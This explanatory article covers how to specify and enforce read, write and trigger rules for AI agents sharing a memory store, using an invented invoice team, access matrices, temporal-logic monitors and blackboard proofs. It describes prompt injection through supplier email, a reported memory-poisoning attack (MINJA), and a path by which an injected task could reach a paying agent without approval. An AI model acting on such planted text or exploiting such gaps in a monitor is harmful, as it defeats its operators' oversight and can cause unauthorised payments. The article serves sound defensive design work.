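# Safety constraints on multi-agent AI systems that share a memory store

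## What is a shared memory store, and why restrict who may use it?

A shared memory store is a collection of data that several computer programs can read or change, and through which they work together. It may be a database, a folder of files, a task list or one long structured document. The programs discussed here are agents, which read input, decide what to do and act, over several steps. A language model now usually makes the decisions. If one agent copies a supplier's invoice into the store and another finds it there and pays it, the two have cooperated without communicating directly. Such arrangements are decades older than language models. Their weakness is that a mistake, or an instruction planted by an outsider, can reach every agent after getting in through only one. They therefore need rules about which agent may read, write or trigger what.

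### Reading, writing and triggering

One line of notation shows how a store enters an agent's decisions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ as

$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i,\; m_t^i,\; \mathcal{Q})$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes at that step, $m$ is what it retrieves from memory, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, in practice the language model together with its prompt. Reading lets the store's contents affect the agent's next decision, so when several agents share one memory, a write by any of them can change what the others do. Writing has two stages in this scheme. The system first selects what is worth keeping from the agent's output, then merges it into the memory, where it may combine duplicates, resolve conflicts or delete old entries. An agent may therefore read text that no agent wrote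 in that form, which makes a bad entry harder to trace.

The third operation, triggering, has no symbol in the formula. A trigger is a change in the store that starts an agent or an action in the outside world. OpenAI's Symphony runs on triggers. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, describe it as a service that polls a project-management board and keeps a coding agent running for every open task. The agents start only on unblocked tasks, so when the team marked one software upgrade as waiting for another, the agents started it only after the other was done. They can also open new tasks, and other agents take up many of these. If no person reviews new tasks first, permission to add a task is in effect permission to start another agent.

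### The blackboard design

By 1976, Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from Carnegie-Mellon University, already combined all three operations. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980) that it interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Interpreting speech involves many guesses that depend on other guesses. For example, a sound may be "till" or "tell", and only the neighbouring words can settle which. The designers therefore let many specialist programs put their guesses in one place and build on each other's.

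The specialist programs shared a global database called the blackboard, which had levels for sound segments, syllables, words and phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis with a credibility rating, for instance that the speaker said FLYING between two points in time. The programs were called knowledge sources, and each had a condition that described when it could contribute and an action that made the contribution. A knowledge source named POM turned sound segments into syllables, and another, MOW, turned syllables into words. When POM recorded a syllable on the blackboard, the new syllable met MOW's condition, so POM never called MOW directly.

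A control component decided what ran and when. Its monitor detected each change to the blackboard and queued every condition program registered for that kind of change. Its scheduler then gave each waiting program a priority, based partly on a short description of the changes each action was likely to make, and ran the one with the highest priority. The scheduler used these descriptions only as forecasts and did not enforce them as limits on what a program could write. Any knowledge source could add a hypothesis or modify an existing one. This was presumably harmless in a speech program whose parts all came from one project, where the designers worried about errors and nobody was trying to insert false data.

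The main difference between coordinating through a store and sending messages is that an entry has no addressee. The writer need not know who will read it, and agents that join later can read it too. A store also spares agents from carrying a growing conversation along, as they must when they talk in chat turns. *AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) gives this as the reason for reviving the blackboard, a type of shared store, in a scientific assistant at Argonne National Laboratory. A central controller that hands out tasks must know what every agent is good at. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. Its main agent posts a request on a blackboard, and helper agents, each in charge of a cluster of data files, decide whether to answer. On three benchmarks, the system solved between 13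 and 57 percent more tasks, in relative terms, than the best alternative tested.

In the same system, the helpers put their answers on a separate board that only the main agent reads, so that the helpers do not influence one another. This reason for restricting access doesn't involve an attacker. With a store, someone has to set rules in advance for who can read what, whereas the sender of a message chooses who receives it.

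### How the design came back

Some recent systems deliberately revive the blackboard design. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes one in which the agents communicate solely through the blackboard and keep no memories of their own, while a language model replaces the old scheduler and picks which agent acts next. Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as a blackboard. *ARIADNE* (2026), which applies the design to programming contests, distinguishes a blackboard from plain shared memory because it accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results in a structured form. Salemi and colleagues instead define the difference as the absence of assigned tasks. The distinction matters little for questions of access, because both kinds are shared stores. *Terrarium* (2025) is a blackboard test bench for safety research on malicious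 agents, compromised communications and misaligned goals.

Other shared stores came into use without reference to work from the 1970s. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature that gives a team of coding agents a common task list. Agents claim tasks from the list, and a file lock stops two agents from claiming the same one. When a task is complete, the software releases the tasks that depended on it. Shared files are another form of store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how several agents can use one store with different levels of access. For example, a company-wide store might be read-only, while each user's store accepts writes.

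Vector memories are the shared stores that least resemble a blackboard. *SMSR* (2026) explains that the system turns a query into a list of numbers, finds the stored entries whose lists point in the most similar direction, and gives those entries to the language model along with the query. Nearly every interaction adds entries. Nobody looks up a particular record, so it is hard to predict who will read what. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) notes that many multi-agent frameworks let agents write their experiences to a common store, from which other agents later retrieve them.

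In one case the blackboard appeared by accident. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks spent four days using coding agents to build a system that replans an airline's flights after a disruption. The agents kept their work plans as files in the common code repository. The engineers told them to commit their changes continually so that faulty builds would be caught early, and each commit included the updated plans. Soon, when one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, another would leave that line alone, then pick up the finished part along with notes on how it worked. The engineers noticed this and began to rely on it. They gave it up when the constant commits overloaded the system that tests each change, and Edwards-Alexander doubts that he could reliably prompt agents to do it again. This is a single anecdote,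 but it suggests a problem for anyone who writes access rules, because a team may have a shared store, with triggers of a sort, that nobody designed or set permissions for.

### An invented invoice team

A small case makes the rules easier to discuss. It is invented. A company runs three agents on one store, which holds four fields for each purchase: the invoice, its status, the supplier's bank details and the payment. The Reader takes in supplier mail and writes the invoice. The Checker examines the invoice and sets its status. The Payer pays. Three rules apply:

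- R1: Only the Checker writes the status.
- R2: The Reader never reads bank details.
- R3: The Payer is triggered only by the Checker's approval of the invoice as it now stands.

The first two rules exist because strangers can email the Reader, and an email may contain text meant to steer it, an attack called prompt injection. An attacker could get their own invoice approved if the Reader could set the status, or obtain bank details if the Reader could read them. R3 requires that the approval come from the Checker and apply to the current text of the invoice, since an approval of last week's version should not count once the amount has changed.

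### Four kinds of failure

Suppose an email persuades the Reader to write "approved" into the status field. R1 does not permit that write, and the remedy is a component that refuses it. In the stores described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the file system rejects any write to a read-only store, whatever the agent intends. A prompt telling the Reader to leave the status alone is a much weaker safeguard. Bhattacharya and Som make the same point about tools. Their planning agents cannot call tools because the software gives them no way to do so, whereas a role defined only in a prompt depends on the agent following it.

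Harmful content is harder to stop when it arrives in a permitted write. The Reader is supposed to write invoices, but it may write one with a forged amount, or one that contains the sentence "the finance department has already verified this supplier". The Checker may then believe it, even though every operation was allowed. Anthropic's documentation warns that injected text can enter the store once and be read as trusted memory in later sessions. *SMSR* reports that one published attack, MINJA, planted its entries about 98 percent of the time in shared settings with GPT-4 and Claude models, though an entry does damage only if an agent later retrieves it and acts on it. *SMSR* also holds that access control which separates data from instructions does not apply to such memories, because a retrieved record works on the model as an example to follow. This seems right about content, but R1 is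 still useful because it limits who can change the status, no matter how persuasive the invoice is.

Permitted operations can also conflict because of their timing. Suppose the Checker reads an invoice for €900, but before it finishes, a corrected email arrives and the Reader changes the amount to €9,000. The Checker then writes "approved", and the Payer sends €9,000. Each agent stayed within its permissions, but R3 still failed. Something similar happened to real agents. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a compiler. They could communicate only through a shared repository, where an agent reserved a task by creating a small text file. Such locks are an old remedy that the designers of Hearsay-II had already studied. The locks worked while the tasks were separate. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect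 one huge task, each hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them moving again by changing the test procedure so that each agent had different files to repair.

Membership, the set of agents that take part, can also change. Suppose the company adds an Archivist to tidy up old entries. Anthropic's memory stores grant read and write access by default, and with a default like that the Archivist could alter the status field as soon as it joined. R1 would then no longer hold, even though the Reader, the Checker and the Payer behave exactly as before. A person does not always decide which agents join. When Claude Code's team feature is on, the software can launch additional agents without a request or confirmation from the user.

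### Terms for checking a design

Testing a few invoices will not show that a design excludes such failures, because it must exclude them in every possible run. A trace is the ordered record of states or events in one run. "Reader writes invoice, Checker reads invoice, Checker writes approved, Payer starts, Payer writes payment" is a trace of the invoice team. (A configuration trace also records which components are active and how they are connected.) AISAC keeps such a trace as it runs, recording each delegation, tool call and retrieval before allowing the next action.

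An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach, such as "no invoice has two payments". A safety property says that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite stretch of a trace. R1 is a safety property because a single write to the status by the Reader violates it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, for example that every invoice eventually gets a status. No finite stretch of a trace can violate this property, because the Checker might still act later. Designers need both kinds of property, because a store that refused every operation would satisfy R1, R2 and R3, but no supplier would ever be paid.

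Model checking automatically explores every state of a simplified model to look for a violation. A model of the invoice team might record the status (empty, approved or rejected), the invoice version (first or second), the version the Checker last read (none, first or second), and whether the payment has gone out. That makes at most 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 states, and a search through them soon finds the run in which the Checker reads version one and the Payer pays version two.

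Theorem proving derives a property from stated assumptions by logical steps, often with a computer checking each step. It can show that R1 holds for any number of invoices, assuming that the store accepts writes to the status only from the holder of the Checker's role and that only the Checker holds that role. The Archivist's case shows how much R1 depends on the second assumption.

Runtime monitoring checks the trace of a running or recorded system against a formal property. A monitor for R3 would raise an alarm, or halt the payment, whenever the Payer starts without a current approval. It covers only the runs that take place, but it checks the real system, whereas a model checker checks a simplified model of it. None of these methods depends on predicting what a language model will write. For example, a model checker can let the Reader put any text into the invoice field and check whether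 R1 still holds.

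## How is a rule about reading, writing or triggering stated precisely?

R1, R2 and R3 are English sentences, but a component that refuses operations needs something it can look up or compute. A table is enough for the simpler rules. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes an access matrix with one row for each domain (a context in which a program has certain powers, here an agent) and one column for each protected object. Each cell lists the agent's rights over the object.

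The typical rights on Lampson's list are read, write and "wakeup". A running process can itself be an object, so a cell can also record that one program may start another. For the invoice team the matrix could look like this:

| | Invoice | Status | Bank details | Payment | Checker | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | read, write | – | – | – | wake | – |
| Checker | read | read, write | read | – | – | wake |
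| Payer | read | read | read | write | – | – |

The Checker reads the bank details to compare the account number on the invoice with the one on file, which a person outside the team maintains. Writing $A[x,f]$ for the rights of agent $x$ over field $f$, R1 is a condition on a whole column and R2 a condition on one cell:

$$\text{R1:}\quad \text{write} \in A[x,\textit{status}] \;\Rightarrow\; x = \text{Checker}$$

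$$\text{R2:}\quad \text{read} \notin A[\text{Reader},\textit{bank details}]$$

This form of R2 covers only direct reading. If the Checker had a comments field and copied an account number into it, the Reader could learn the number there without any change to the cell. Noninterference is a stricter condition that rules out every such route, but it cannot be expressed as rights over single fields.

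The matrix also depends on knowing who is making each request. Lampson gives the example of a process named 6389 that sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9. The receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, because the system puts the sender's name in front and the sender cannot alter it. A store for agents should likewise take the caller's identity from the connection or credential, never from text in which an agent claims to be the Checker, because a planted email can get a language model to write that claim.

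Most cells in a large matrix are empty, so systems rarely store it whole. They can attach each column to its object as an access control list, or give each agent its own row as a set of capabilities. For R1 the list is more convenient because it shows every agent that may write the status in one place, whereas finding them from capabilities would require inspecting every agent.

### Shorter ways to write the matrix

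If the company runs forty Readers, it needs forty identical rows. Role-based access control avoids this by giving rights to roles and then putting agents into roles. In the base model of Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, a relation $PA$ pairs permissions with roles, and another relation pairs users with roles. A user opens a session $s$, activates some of their roles, and then has every permission that belongs to any active role:

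$$\text{permissions}(s) = \bigcup_{r \,\in\, \text{roles}(s)} \{\, p \mid (p,r) \in PA \,\}$$

Roles change the meaning of R1 slightly, because "only the Checker" becomes "only an agent in the Checker role". If one agent has both the Reader and Checker roles, R1 is still formally satisfied, but the program that opens strangers' email can now set the status. Sandhu and colleagues address this with mutually exclusive roles, which no user may hold together. Their example is a cheque that needs both an accounting clerk and an account manager.

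Attribute-based access control decides each request by a rule about attributes of the agent, the object and the surroundings, such as the time of day. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. The same rule covers a newly hired nurse once the right attributes are assigned. The invoice company might let a Payer read a supplier's bank details only if both belong to the same national office. If the company used roles instead, twelve offices would need twelve Payer roles, and a further condition on currency would multiply them again, a problem known as "role explosion". The guide treats the older methods as special cases of attribute-based control, since an access control list tests the attribute "identity" and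 a role-based rule tests "role".

R3 doesn't fit the matrix, and roles don't help. The cell in the Checker's row always lets it wake the Payer, but that request should succeed only if the Checker's approval covers the invoice's current text. It should fail if the Reader has since changed €900 to €9,000. Sandhu and colleagues explicitly leave such cases out of their model. They mention a purchase requisition that must pass through several steps before anyone issues an order, and suggest building control of the sequence on top of roles. Attributes could express R3 if each invoice carried its current version number and the version number the Checker approved. Some component would then have to keep those numbers correct, and the rule would depend on the store's contents at the moment of the request.

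### Rules that look at the store's contents

Bessani, Correia and colleagues work out rules of this kind in full in *Sharing Memory between Byzantine Processes using Policy-Enforced Tuple Spaces*. A tuple space is a shared store where programs put records, called tuples, and find them by pattern instead of by address. A Byzantine process is one that may deviate from its specification in any way. This assumption suits language-model agents because it covers an agent influenced by a planted instruction without requiring a theory of how the instruction works.

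Every request to the space passes through a reference monitor, a component that can refuse it. The monitor decides from the caller's identity, the operation with its arguments, and the current contents of the space. It refuses any request that matches no rule. The simplest example in the paper is a register that holds one number $r$. Only three processes may write to it, and only a number larger than the present one:

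$$\text{execute}(\text{write}(v)) \;\text{:-}\; \text{invoke}(p,\text{write}(v)) \,\wedge\, p \in \{p_1,p_2,p_3\} \,\wedge\, v > r$$

The sign ":-" means that the left side holds if the right side does. The condition on $p$ is an ordinary access control list, but no such list can express the condition $v > r$.

Such rules can let processes agree on a value, 0 or 1, even when up to $t$ of them are faulty. Each process may post one proposal. To record a decision, a process must name at least $t+1$ processes that proposed that value, and the monitor checks those names against the proposals in the store. Since at most $t$ processes are faulty, at least one of those named is correct. A faulty process can therefore record a value only if a correct process proposed it. The rules also save memory. With 13 processes, up to 4 of them faulty, this method needs fewer than 100 bits of shared memory, while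 an earlier one based on access control lists needed 1,764.

The same approach works for R3. Let the store number the versions of each invoice $i$, and let every approval name the version $v$ that the Checker read:

$$\text{execute}(\text{approve}(i,v)) \;\text{:-}\; \text{invoke}(p,\text{approve}(i,v)) \,\wedge\, p = \text{Checker} \,\wedge\, v = \text{current}(i)$$

$$\text{execute}(\text{start Payer}(i)) \;\text{:-}\; \text{approved}(i) = \text{current}(i)$$

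$\text{approved}(i)$ is the version named in the latest approval. In the run with the changed amount, the Checker submits an approval of version 1 when the current version is 2. The monitor refuses it, and the Checker has to read the invoice again. Adopting the rule means that the Checker must name a version in each approval, because a bare "approved" would not identify which text it had checked. The rule also requires that nothing changes between the monitor's test and the operation itself. Bessani and colleagues assume this by treating each operation as if it took effect at a single instant.

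### Rules that look at the past

Some stores keep no version numbers, and some events, such as a read, leave no mark in the store at all. A rule about such events has to refer to the trace, and temporal logic is the usual language for that. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The box $\Box$ means "at every step", so R1 becomes

$$\Box\,\big(\text{write}(x,\textit{status}) \rightarrow x = \text{Checker}\big)$$

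R3 needs an operator that looks backwards. The formula $\varphi \;\mathsf{S}\; \psi$, read "$\varphi$ since $\psi$", is true now if $\psi$ was true at some step up to now and $\varphi$ has been true at every step after that. Five events matter for a given invoice: someone *changes* it, the Checker *reads* it, the Checker *approves* or *rejects* it, and the Payer starts to *pay* it. A natural first attempt is

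$$\Box\,\big(\text{pay} \rightarrow (\neg\text{change} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{approve})\big)$$

This requires that the Checker has approved the invoice and that nobody has changed it since. It looks right, but it misses the €9,000 payment. There the change came before the approval, so the formula is true. The rule also has to require that the Checker had read the latest text when it approved:

$$\Box\,\Big(\text{pay} \rightarrow \big(\neg(\text{change} \vee \text{reject}) \;\mathsf{S}\; (\text{approve} \wedge (\neg\text{change} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{read}))\big)\Big)$$

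The new version also withdraws an approval when the Checker later rejects the invoice. Mistakes like the one in the first attempt are easy to make, and no proof about the formula will reveal them. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider suggests checking a formal rule against the informal requirement by deriving consequences from the rule or trying it on scenarios.

An automaton can replace the formula. It processes the trace one event at a time and stores only which of three states the invoice is in. The invoice is "Unread" if the Checker has not read its current text, "Read" if the Checker has read that text but not approved it, and "Approved" if the Checker has read and approved it. Each invoice starts as "Unread".

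| State | change | read | approve | reject | pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | Unread | Read | Unread | Unread | refuse |
| Read | Unread | Read | Approved | Read | refuse |
| Approved | Unread | Approved | Approved | Read | Approved |

One good trace is change, read, approve, pay. The automaton passes through Unread, Read and Approved, and it allows the payment. In the bad trace, which is change, read, change, approve, pay, the second change returns the invoice from Read to Unread. The approval then has no effect, and the automaton blocks the payment.

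The table also makes gaps in the rule easier to notice. For instance, the rule allows two payments on one approval, which the company could prevent by having "pay" lead back to Unread. Also, "read" records only that the store delivered the text to the Checker. No rule of this form can ensure that the Checker examined the text properly.

Algorithms can build such automata from formulas. Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* gives an algorithm that turns a backward-looking formula into a monitoring program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace. The Spot software library's documentation page *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor* shows a similar translation for forward-looking formulas. For the rule that red is never followed immediately by yellow, Spot produces a two-state automaton.

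*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that applies temporal rules to the record of an agent's tool calls. The rules may refer to the outputs of past calls but not of the current one. This restriction makes sense for any monitor that has to decide before the call runs.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however well someone writes them down. The reason lies in the distinction between safety and liveness, which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state for ever) and a property $P$ as a set of such runs. Let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

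$$\forall \sigma:\;\; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

That is, every run outside $P$ reaches a point after which no continuation $\beta$ can bring it back. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\;\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Many ordinary requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "The Payer pays this invoice, but not before the Checker approves it" combines a safety property (no payment before approval) with a liveness property (a payment eventually). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is such a combination. For a given $P$, the safety part contains all runs that never pass a point of no return, after which no continuation is in $P$. The liveness part contains all runs that are in $P$ or have passed such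 a point. A run in both parts must therefore be in $P$. The second part is a liveness property because any finite beginning either can be continued into a run in $P$ or has already passed a point of no return, in which case every continuation belongs to the liveness part.

Schneider used this distinction to find the limits of monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes only one run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or violates by itself. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must stop it, even if a later event would have put things right, because the program might halt before that event. Any rejection must also come after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these three requirements are safety properties, so a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties.

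R1, R2 and R3 all pass this test. Basin and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, count history-based access rules such as R3 among the enforceable ones. The promise that every invoice eventually gets a status fails the test. So does noninterference, because whether the Reader's input made a difference depends on what would have happened with different input. The result also covers a store that refuses a single operation and lets the agent carry on, because Schneider found that adding this milder response does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules. Separate monitors can be freely combined to enforce all their rules at once, so the company could check R1 at the status field and R3 where the Payer starts.

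A monitor that works by stopping the agents can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. "No supplier waits more than 30 days for a decision" is a safety property, because a violation can be identified on day 31. But the monitor cannot prevent that violation, because days keep passing after the agents stop. If the limit were 30 program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program, though the supplier would still have no decision.

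A monitor that can suppress or insert events can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study such monitors in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. The monitor can hold back a series of events while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is complete and valid, much as a database treats a transaction. For example, if every payment must come with a ledger entry, the monitor can hold the payment until the entry arrives and then let both through. They require that the output always obey the rule and that valid runs come out unchanged. They prove that these monitors can enforce every safety property enforceable by stopping the program, as well as some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness.

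The monitor still cannot enforce the requirement that every invoice eventually gets a status if invoices keep overlapping. Suppose invoice 2 arrives before invoice 1 has its status, invoice 3 arrives before invoice 2 has its status, and so on forever. Every invoice eventually gets its status, but there is always another one waiting. A monitor that holds events back until all the invoices have a status would therefore never release them. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about programs that open and close resources. The monitor could instead set a deadline and write "rejected" itself, but it would then sometimes overrule a Checker that was merely slow, and R1 would need an exception for the monitor.

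Holding events back also has a practical limit. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor cannot hold the email back and simulate sending it, because the reply must come from outside. A Payer that needs the bank's confirmation before its next step has the same problem. The monitor has to decide whether to allow or refuse actions like these before they happen.

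### Authority passes along triggers

In the matrix, the Reader has no right to pay or to start the Payer. Yet a payment usually begins when the Reader writes an invoice. The new invoice starts the Checker, and the Checker's approval starts the Payer. The right to write into a field that starts another agent therefore gives the writer part of that agent's authority.

This indirect reach is easy to compute. Let $T(f)$ be the set of agents that a change in field $f$ can start, and draw an arrow from agent $x$ to agent $y$ whenever $x$ can start $y$ by writing something:

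$$x \to y \quad\text{if}\quad \text{write} \in A[x,f] \;\wedge\; y \in T(f) \;\text{ for some field } f$$

The reach of an agent is everything it can get to by following arrows, which mathematicians call the transitive closure of the graph. The search for the Reader's reach begins with the set {Reader}. The Reader can write the invoice, which starts the Checker, so the Checker joins the set. The Checker can write the status, which starts the Payer, so the Payer joins too. The Payer writes only the payment field, which starts no agent, so the search ends. Every round except the last adds at least one agent, so a computer needs very little time even for a team of several hundred.

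| Agent | Fields it may write | Fields it can cause a change in |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | invoice | invoice, status, payment |
| Checker | status | status, payment |
| Payer | payment | payment |

The last column is an upper bound. It shows that a write by the Reader can lead to a payment, not that the Reader can obtain any payment it chooses. How much influence the Reader has depends on the Checker. A persuasive invoice may have much more effect on a language model that reads it as text than on a short program that compares it with a purchase order, which might let very little influence through. The calculation also assumes that the matrix and the triggers are fixed, so it has to be repeated if agents can create other agents or pass on their rights.

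The company wants incoming invoices to lead to payments, so a rule about payments cannot simply cut the Reader off from the Payer. R3 instead has to ensure that every path to the Payer goes through a valid approval, which means "pay" in the formula must cover every start of the Payer, whatever the cause. Schneider similarly notes that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, and that there may be many, some hidden deep in the system.

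We can look for gaps by deleting the arrow for the Checker's approval from the graph and recomputing the Reader's reach. In the team as described, that reach no longer includes the Payer. But if the company adds a shared task list, as in OpenAI's Symphony, lets every agent add tasks, and has the Payer take up any task marked "payment", the Reader can reach the Payer through the list without approval. A monitor that watches only the status field would miss this, but one that applies R3 every time the Payer starts would refuse the payment because the invoice is still Unread.

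## How were such rules written and proved for blackboard systems?

The calculation of an agent's reach assumed a fixed set of agents with fixed permissions. In a blackboard system, however, knowledge sources may start and stop while the system runs, and their connections to the blackboard may change. *On the Specification of Constraints for Dynamic Architectures* (Marmsoler, 2017) introduced a notation for rules about such systems and used it to specify the blackboard design. Marmsoler then proved that a system following the rules solves the problems given to it, even those that no single source could solve alone. Textbooks had long claimed this, but according to Marmsoler's doctoral thesis, *Axiomatic Specification and Interactive Verification of Architectural Design Patterns in FACTum* (2019), which continues the work, descriptions of such designs usually came without a proof of the claimed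 guarantee.

### Components, connections and traces

A component in this model is anything that computes and exchanges messages, such as an agent or the store itself. At a given moment it is a tuple

$$(d,\; L,\; I,\; O,\; \mu)$$

Here $d$ is the component's name, $I$ and $O$ are its input and output ports, and $L$ is its local ports, which hold settings. The function $\mu$ gives the set of messages, possibly empty, at each port at that moment. A component's ports and the values of its local ports stay the same throughout a run. For example, a knowledge source has a local port that lists the problems it can solve.

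An architecture configuration is a pair $(C', N)$. $C'$ is the set of components active at that moment. $N$ gives, for each input port of an active component, the set of output ports connected to it. An inactive component does not appear in the configuration, so it can neither send nor receive. A connected input port $i$ holds exactly the messages on the output ports that feed it:

$$N(i) \neq \emptyset \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(i) = \bigcup_{o \,\in\, N(i)} \mu(o)$$

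The thesis correctly applies this condition to connected ports. The 2017 paper mistakenly prints it for unconnected ports, which would let connected ports hold anything.

A configuration trace is an infinite sequence of such configurations, one for each step. A short stretch for the invoice team could look like this:

| Step | Active components | Connection in use | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | store, Reader | Reader to store | invoice, version 1 |
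| 1 | store, Checker | store to Checker | invoice, version 1 |
| 2 | store, Checker | Checker to store | "approved, version 1" |
| 3 | store, Payer | store to Payer | invoice and bank details |

A property is a set of traces, as in Alpern and Schneider's work, so the same distinction between safety and liveness applies. Here, though, a trace records which agents are present and which of them are connected, as well as the data.

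### Three kinds of constraint

Behavior constraints govern what a component sends, given what it has received. Activation constraints govern when a component must or must not be active, and connection constraints govern which ports are connected. Marmsoler writes all of them in temporal logic with two extra predicates. $\lVert c \rVert$ means that component $c$ is active, and $c.p \rightsquigarrow c'.p'$ means that input port $p$ of $c$ receives from output port $p'$ of $c'$. The formulas use $\Diamond$ to mean "at some step from now on", in addition to $\Box$.

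The notation also distinguishes flexible variables, which can stand for a different component at each step, from rigid variables, which stand for the same component throughout the run. The rule "Exactly one store is active at every step" is therefore ambiguous. An empty store could replace the original at step 50 without breaking the rule if the variable is flexible, but not if it is rigid.

Marmsoler and Gleirscher (2016), in *On Activation, Connection, and Behavior in Dynamic Architectures*, had already distinguished the three kinds, but some rules don't divide neatly into them. For example, the rule "whenever the Checker is sending something, the Payer is inactive" can't be replaced with one rule about activation alone and another about messages. The activation rule would have to allow an active Payer, because that is harmless while the Checker isn't sending. The message rule would have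 to allow the Checker to send, because that is harmless while the Payer is inactive. Together, the two rules would allow both at once, which the original rule forbids.

Marmsoler's notation avoids this by letting activation and connection constraints refer to messages too. The thesis divides a specification into two parts, one for the behavior of each type of component and one for activation and connections. It proves that the two parts hold separately if and only if both hold in the combined system.

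### The invoice rules in this notation

Marmsoler's examples do not include invoices, and the following translation of R1, R2 and R3 is not his. It treats the store as a component $s$. An agent writes to a field when the field's input port receives from the agent's output port, and it reads a field when the connection runs the other way. Let $r$ stand for any Reader and $p$ for any Payer:

$$\text{R1:}\quad \Box\; \forall r,p:\; \neg(s.\textit{status}_{in} \rightsquigarrow r.\textit{out}) \;\wedge\; \neg(s.\textit{status}_{in} \rightsquigarrow p.\textit{out})$$

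$$\text{R2:}\quad \Box\; \forall r:\; \neg(r.\textit{in} \rightsquigarrow s.\textit{bank}_{out})$$

R1 in this form lists the roles that may not write the status, so a new role such as the Archivist could write it without violating the formula. Marmsoler's diagrams avoid this problem by forbidding every connection that isn't drawn. They show component types as boxes, with lines between their ports for the allowed connections. An Archivist with no line to the status could not write it.

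In the 2017 version, a line also makes the connection compulsory whenever both components are active. That is too rigid for permissions, since a Checker may be allowed to write without being connected all the time. The thesis lets a line have two conditions, one for when the connection must exist and one for when it must not. If neither condition holds, the connection is optional.

R3 is an activation constraint. Suppose each invoice $i$ has its own Payer component $p_i$, and the store publishes the current version number and the version the Checker last approved:

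$$\text{R3:}\quad \Box\; \forall i:\; \lVert p_i \rVert \;\rightarrow\; \textit{approved}(i) = \textit{current}(i)$$

The formula is stricter than the English rule because it covers the start of the Payer and every later step. If the Reader changes the amount while the Payer is at work, the Payer must stop. The formula is looser in one respect, because it requires a valid approval to exist but not to have caused the start. If a timer started the Payer on an invoice with a current approval, the formula would be satisfied.

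### The blackboard specification

The blackboard specification assumes a relation $q \prec p$, meaning that $q$ is a subproblem of $p$, and a function $\textit{solve}$ that gives each problem its one correct solution. Nobody has to know either in advance, and the system's purpose is to compute $\textit{solve}$. The relation must be well-founded, which means that no chain of ever smaller subproblems goes on forever. A problem therefore can't be its own subproblem, either directly or through other subproblems.

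Four channels link the blackboard with the knowledge sources. The blackboard publishes the open problems on one ($o_p$) and the solutions found so far on another ($c_s$). A source uses the third ($r_p$) to make offers. An offer is a pair $(p, P)$, which means that the source can solve $p$ once it has solutions to all the problems in the set $P$. It sends new solutions on the fourth ($n_s$). In words, the constraints are as follows, with each one classified by Alpern and Schneider's definitions:

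| Kind | Requirement | Safety or liveness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior of the blackboard | It eventually publishes every solution it receives | liveness |
| | It eventually lists as open every subproblem named in an offer | liveness |
| | It keeps an open problem on the list until the problem is solved | safety |
| Behavior of a source | It offers to solve only problems on its own local list | safety |
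| | The subproblems in its offer are all smaller than the problem itself | safety |
| | If it receives an open problem that it can solve, it eventually makes an offer | liveness |
| | If it receives correct solutions to all the subproblems, it eventually sends the correct solution | liveness |
| Activation | One blackboard, always the same, is active at every step | safety |
| | If a solution that a source needs appears on the blackboard, the source is active at some step when it is there | liveness |
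| Connection | Each channel connects the blackboard with the sources | safety |
| | No channel is connected to the wrong port, such as solutions to the port for offers | safety |

The last two requirements on a source's behavior carry most of the weight in the proof. In a simplified notation, for every source $ks$ and every pair $(p,P)$, the final one is

$$\Box\,\Big(\text{offer}_{ks}(p,P) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{q \,\in\, P} \Diamond\,\text{receive}_{ks}(q) \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond\,\text{send}_{ks}(p)\Big)$$

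Here $\text{receive}_{ks}(q)$ means that the source receives the correct solution to $q$, and $\text{send}_{ks}(p)$ means that it sends the correct solution to $p$.

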